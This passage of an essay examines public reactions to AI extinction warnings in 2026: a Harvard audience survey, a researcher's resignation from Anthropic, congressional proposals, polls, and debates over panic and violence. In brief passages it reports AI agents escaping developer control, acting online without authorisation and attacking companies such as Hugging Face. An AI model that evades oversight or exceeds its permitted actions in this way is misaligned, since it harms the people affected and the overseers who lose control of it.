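That same month, Soares helped measure how the book's argument affects an audience. On 11 March 2026 he spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys from before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after responses of 89 of them.

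For the main question, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range than before, 6 chose a lower one and 54 did not change their answer.

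| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. The share who agreed with the 2023 statement, quoted word for word, that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People also became more confident in their estimates, and those with little prior familiarity gained the most confidence.

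Kestin and Soares conclude that an event like this can change how people see the risk, especially newcomers. That is probably right for this audience, but its members had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the researchers, unlike the audience, were not asked to assume unimpeded development. Some audience members may have given higher answers the second time because they felt the event called for them. The study had no control group that heard a different talk or none, and no later survey to show whether the change lasted. Soares, who co-wrote the paper, was also testing his own book and argument.

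Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. With so few people, this could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh Kestin's counterarguments, such as that training on human writing makes AI systems better at understanding human values. If so, some of the change in newcomers' estimates came from hearing a persuasive case before they knew enough to question it. The survey also can't show whether blunt wording works better than moderate wording, because the audience didn't hear a moderate version.

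### Coxon's resignation

The warning reached its largest audience six months later, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. On 8 September he posted seven messages on X. He had spent three years working on the early stages of training AI models, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

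Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time senior people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the company, wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

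*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that by 13 September the first post had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Not every view means that someone read the post, but the story also spread far beyond technology news. The Ringer, a sports and culture site, discussed Coxon in *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), a long comic article that set out to rank the ways the world might end.

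Some of this was the result of skilled publicity. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal, and that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert, an AI researcher who considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, thinks that Coxon was sincere and that nobody expected the reaction. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, also accepts that Coxon was sincere, but describes him as a long-standing believer in AI doom whose network knew how to use the press. If Coxon held these views before he joined the companies, his resignation is weaker evidence that the work itself alarmed him. That does not explain away the warnings from Hubinger and Marks, who had their own positions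 to lose.

After their statements, nobody could dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee, which is the effect the common-knowledge argument predicts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree" and published a plan to keep building. Agreement among industry leaders failed to stop the race, as it had after the 2023 statement. This time, however, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown within days, according to *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

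The blogger wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complained that Hubinger had announced a chance of human extinction "as if it were a fun little factoid". The post also criticised the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris for surrounding his estimate with dry qualifications. Shlegeris had written that there was perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year, with readers dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. Soares would recognise both complaints, since people find a frightening number hard to believe when the speaker does not sound frightened.

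### Congress and the president

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, also quotes Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican who wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, who signed the 2023 statement, promoted an existing bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee.

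At least one committee's top Democrat thought the bluntness had backfired. The lawmaker said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Moderates have long warned of that reaction. But the lawmaker supported the select committee and agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better.

The strongest proposal came on 23 September from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their bill, described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, as well as systems that show warning signs such as deceiving people or modifying their own functions. It would pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules, and it would direct that department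 to seek international agreements on a ban. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

Sanders and Casar, both sitting legislators, were now proposing a ban close to what Yudkowsky had asked for in TIME. The proposal divided people who share the worry. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the two for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

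Republicans, who controlled both chambers of Congress, showed little interest. Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections. Many Democrats spoke of addressing AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

President Donald Trump rejected the warnings, and on 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he also called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared the fears to warnings about climate change. The Associated Press story in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) adds that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

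At the United Nations a week later, Trump again attacked what he called a "globalist scheme" to restrict the technology, Roll Call reports. He complained that the word "artificial" makes AI seem fake, and said he would speak of superintelligence instead, adding that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Advocates of candour seldom discuss the danger that a leader could come to believe that superintelligence is possible and enormously powerful, but not that it would escape control, and so naturally decide to build it first.

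### The warnings and the summer's incidents

Coxon posted at the end of a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly escaped their developers' control. Yudkowsky and colleagues date the first breakouts inside OpenAI to May, large waves of unauthorised online activity to June, and attacks on other companies, including Hugging Face, to July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that events had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Lambert argues that a fairly ordinary resignation drew wide attention because these incidents, together with AI's breakthroughs in mathematics, had already persuaded many outsiders that they should care about AI.

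The timing suggests that the incidents and Coxon's post both contributed to the rush of proposals. The incidents had been public for more than a month before the post, but the rush came after it. The book and Leike's resignation came before the incidents and set off no comparable rush. This is only one episode, though, and Congress's usual August recess may explain part of the delay.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for assessing and monitoring AI systems. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they based their case on "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems". A senator could accept that argument and still think extinction absurd. The Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence is much harder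 to explain by hacking alone, because a government worried only about cyberattacks would not need such a ban.

Even there, the two causes are hard to separate. Sanders argued that companies whose leaders "acknowledge they are losing control" should not be allowed to go further, and he compared the possible damage to Chernobyl or a pandemic. Marks had pointed to the escaped agents in his warning. The incidents gave the insiders concrete examples to cite when they told the public that worse could follow. MIRI, which has good reason to credit the warnings, attributes the new public conversation to Coxon's resignation, the calls for a slowdown and the incidents together.

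Some advocates now plan around possible AI incidents. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He advises campaigners to focus on the AI companies and California's government, but to lobby Congress or the White House for a pause if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack occurs in the next six months.

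## Whether the warnings cause panic, and how advocates answer

Critics of the autumn warnings often complained that the warnings were spreading panic. Panic is fear that leads people to act harmfully or irrationally, whereas someone who is only worried may act sensibly or carry on as before. Critics use the word for at least four complaints: that the warnings stir up more fear than the evidence justifies, make people anxious, persuade people that nothing can help, and could move someone to violence. These complaints need separate answers, because an accurate warning can still leave its audience in despair.

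### Fear beyond the evidence

The investor Marc Andreessen made the first complaint at length in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He argues that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, "a social contagion" that convinces people the technology will destroy the world or society. He accepts that some of them did harm and that a panic can grow from a legitimate concern. But he sees no legitimate concern about extinction, because he regards AI as code that people own and control, with no more goals of its own than a toaster. He also asks what observation could prove the pessimists wrong.

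A history of false alarms is a good reason to start out sceptical, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that can act on its own. Andreessen's claim that people control AI looks much less plausible after AI agents escaped in summer 2026, though those incidents don't show that AI could kill everyone. His question about evidence is still fair, and anyone who is nearly certain of extinction should be able to name something that would lower their estimate.

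Most critics in September 2026 were less dismissive. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who blindly believe the extinction claims will miss real risks such as economic upheaval. This is a version of the distraction charge. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called anxiety about AI rational but described the ten days of talk after Coxon's resignation as "absurd and irresponsible", a criticism that people who take the risk seriously can share.

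Advocates answer that fear is appropriate if the danger is real. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, titled a 2025 speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He finds it "inherently very scary" that something is happening inside AI systems that their makers can't fully explain or predict.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) defends alarm by comparing forecasters' track records. He says he used to think that young researchers who worked on rogue AI were wasting their talent, but changed his mind after checking old predictions. An engineer who checked 26 forecasts by the AI critic Ed Zitron found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in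 which AI kills most of humanity in 2030, and Bregman reports that progress is running five months ahead of it.

This is a good reason to trust Kokotajlo over Zitron on how fast AI will improve. But as Bregman grants, the successful predictions were about what AI can do. Nobody has a track record on whether very capable AI kills people, and a person can expect rapid progress without expecting extinction.

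If "the danger is real" means that AI will probably kill everyone, the advocates' answer assumes what is in dispute. The answer is much stronger if the phrase means only that the chance is too high to ignore, which many people who reject the book's title would accept. Some fear is appropriate at 5%, as it is for a patient facing an operation with that risk of death. But people who hear only that everyone will die may feel a level of fear that is appropriate only if extinction is nearly certain.

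In *Are you saying we should panic?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they want officials to take the problem seriously but "don't see how panicking would help". They point out that societies did not survive the Second World War or the Cold War by panicking, and they ask for "level heads".

### The autumn polls

Four polls from the weeks after Coxon's posts give some idea of how the American public reacted. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes Politico's online poll of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September. Quinnipiac University Poll released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults, on 30 September. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that followed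 in early October.

| Poll | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico | Pausing because AI is "good enough", or continuing because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
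| Quinnipiac | Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC | The speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The fourth poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that the public wants to slow development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac found similar views on pace. Given four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Politico's figure for a pause was larger, probably partly because its question contrasted a pause with building ever more advanced systems.

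Few of these questions have earlier versions for comparison. Meyer (2023), in *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat*, reported a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% thought AI could threaten humanity and 22% disagreed. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about loss of control at around 60% in various polls up to 2025. Politico's three answers add up to 63%. The wording differs too much to measure a trend, but there is no sign of a sudden rise in concern.

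The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in both March and September 2026 whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March, despite the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation in between. The question is about daily life, so fear of extinction could have risen without changing the answers.

None of these polls measures panic. A respondent who ticks "very concerned" may lie awake at night or may not think about AI again for a month. If the 17% in the Politico poll are representative, more than 40 million American adults consider it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, yet most of them evidently still go to work. Respondents also chose policies that worried people might reasonably ask for, such as safety standards and a slower pace. But a national poll would miss a small number of people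 in severe distress.

Advocates often say that people usually react to warnings with too little fear. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* describes ridicule, denial and disbelief as the normal first responses, and says that fear often comes only after long thought. It cites the 11 September attacks, when survivors waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers and about 1,000 people shut down their computers first. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement.

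This is decent evidence that the earlier warnings did not set off a mass panic. But PauseAI goes too far in explaining most disbelief as a way of avoiding a frightening truth. The people in the towers were in a burning building, while someone who has read the arguments about AI and finds them weak may not be denying a real danger.

### Anxiety

Warnings that don't cause panic can still do harm if they make many people miserable. The journalist Kat Tenbarge made this complaint days after Coxon's posts, writing in *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) that apocalyptic claims from the industry have "the effect of terrorizing the public". After she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon on Instagram, she received many messages, some from anxious people and others from people who did not understand why a company would say its work might end humanity.

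The messages show that some people were upset, but not how many or for how long. The evidence on young people is just as limited. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic and worries about "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose". The AP-NORC poll found more concern about the speed of AI among people under 30 than among those 60 or over. But young people also have more of their working lives ahead of them, and their concern may have little to do with extinction.

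The earlier studies of AI warnings, including the Harvard survey, do not settle whether the warnings cause panic, because none of them measured distress. A useful study would randomly assign people to a blunt warning, a moderate one or no warning, then ask about sleep, mood and hopelessness some weeks later.

On PauseAI's page, the writer admits to feeling "stressed and anxious" while writing it, partly from fear and partly from the pressure to do something. In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, and Ivanov, a psychotherapist for people working on AI safety, discuss how people cope with the belief that AI could cause human extinction.

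Advocates mainly answer the complaint that warnings cause panic by appealing to people's rights. If a danger is serious, they argue, withholding it to spare people's feelings treats adults as unfit to decide about their own lives. This is a convincing objection to silence, since distress alone would rarely justify hiding a real threat to someone's life, but it doesn't justify every way of giving the warning. A doctor with bad news still has to give the odds, avoid needless cruelty and explain what the patient can do. Campaigners can do the same without understating what they believe, and they have more reason to because, unlike a doctor, they cannot see who is listening.

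### Fatalism

*AI Fear Is Natural*, an essay from Katie Couric Media, argues that the doomsday story "fuels paralysis instead of progress" and scares teachers, nurses, parents and small business owners away from discussions they should be part of.

PauseAI accepts that warnings can cause panic. It says that grasping the danger can feel like receiving a cancer diagnosis, and that the problem can seem too big to tackle. It therefore follows the warning with a request for help. The page ends with a section headed "But you can help!", which suggests writing a letter, going to a protest, donating or joining a group.

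Research on dangers other than AI supports this advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 articles, covering 27,372 people, on messages that try to change people's behaviour by frightening them. On average, these messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. They worked better when they told people that they could take the recommended step and that it would help, and when the step was a single action, such as getting screened, rather than a repeated one. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

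That last finding counts against the claim that fear generally paralyses people. But the studies measured whether people moved towards the recommended action, not whether they felt hopeless. The comparison with AI is also weakest on how much the recommended action can achieve, because someone who goes for a cancer screening can lower their own chance of dying from cancer, while someone who writes to a politician about AI has almost no individual effect on whether humanity survives.

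This is a problem especially for candid campaigners. PauseAI says that small actions "have a real impact", and sometimes they do. Constituents' emails helped PauseAI's letter to Google DeepMind a lot, but they brought ControlAI very few signatures. Campaigners who refuse to understate the danger should also avoid exaggerating what such actions can achieve. An honest campaigner would say that one letter will probably change little, but that many might persuade a government to act.

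Such a request is harder to make alongside a very high estimate of the risk. Yudkowsky's figure of 99.5% leaves little chance that a letter will help. His estimate assumes that governments will probably fail to act, and he argues that a treaty could still save everyone. Someone who hears the number without that assumption could easily conclude that trying is pointless.

Fatalism about AI can also have causes other than extinction warnings. The AP-NORC report quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry was losing his job.

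### Violence

Andreessen wrote in 2023 that belief in AI risk had become a cult and that some cults end in violence. Two cases since then have made the accusation more serious.

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, 27, was threatening to go to the company's San Francisco offices and "murder people". Kirchner had co-founded Stop AI, a protest group whose founders had belonged to PauseAI. Holly Elmore of PauseAI said she had expelled them because they wanted to commit civil disobedience. Kirchner disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI said it had removed him in 2025 and remained committed to nonviolence.

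On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors and threatened to burn the building. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged at a court hearing in July.

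PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that Moreno-Gama had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

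San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, responded by urging the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Weiss-Blatt said that Elmore had never advocated violence, but argued that when people such as Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme ...".

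The two cases make her concern reasonable, but they don't establish how much the warnings contributed. Both men had taken part in groups or online spaces concerned with AI risk, as have many thousands of people who never threatened anyone. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that violent threats against AI companies were rising by July, but people are also angry at these companies about jobs and other harms. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause. He advised engaging with them, because people who feel ignored may become more extreme.

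The campaigns make a similar argument about themselves. PauseAI says that without peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said after the attack that organising was all the more important "to give people something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but nobody can count the people a peaceful group has kept from violence. Kirchner is an awkward case for the argument, because he had helped to found a protest group and so already had an alternative to violence.

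In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) replies that individual violence could not work. He argues that if one executive or company disappeared, others would take over the work, and that stopping 5% of AI research would merely delay everyone's death. In his view, preventing it requires a ban that applies everywhere, which only governments can impose. He distinguishes the force behind a law, which people can foresee and avoid by obeying, from attacks that nobody can predict. To critics who say that anyone who really believed in the danger would turn to violence, he answers that "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer", however desperate a parent may be.

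Some commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* were uneasy that its case against violence rested so heavily on the claim that violence would not work. Yudkowsky also holds that good ends do not justify such means, and the book's website tells people tempted to reason otherwise to follow firm moral rules. Another commenter thought the puppy comparison would not persuade a potential attacker, who believes that someone like Altman is helping to cause the danger. A third asked what should happen "when the Law refuses to act". On Yudkowsky's reasoning, the answer stays the same, because an attack would be just as useless under a government that does nothing.

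He also claims that violent movements lose public sympathy and then fail. One commenter described a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which pooled experiments where people read about peaceful or violent protests. Reading about peaceful protest raised support for the protesters' cause by 0.25 standard deviations, while reading about violence lowered it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from no effect. The result favours peaceful protest but is weaker evidence that violence drives supporters away.

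Yudkowsky mocks the idea that AI must be safe because someone might cite its dangers to justify violence. He is right that the consequences of a belief do not make it false. But Weiss-Blatt is criticizing what people say in public, and the consequences of public statements matter. Advocates appeal to consequences when they argue that plain warnings will produce better laws, so they have to count the possible harm as well. That possible harm is a reason for them to reject violence every time they describe the danger, as PauseAI and Yudkowsky do, and to watch for followers who seem desperate. It would be a reason for silence only if the added risk of violence outweighed the value of a warning that might be true.
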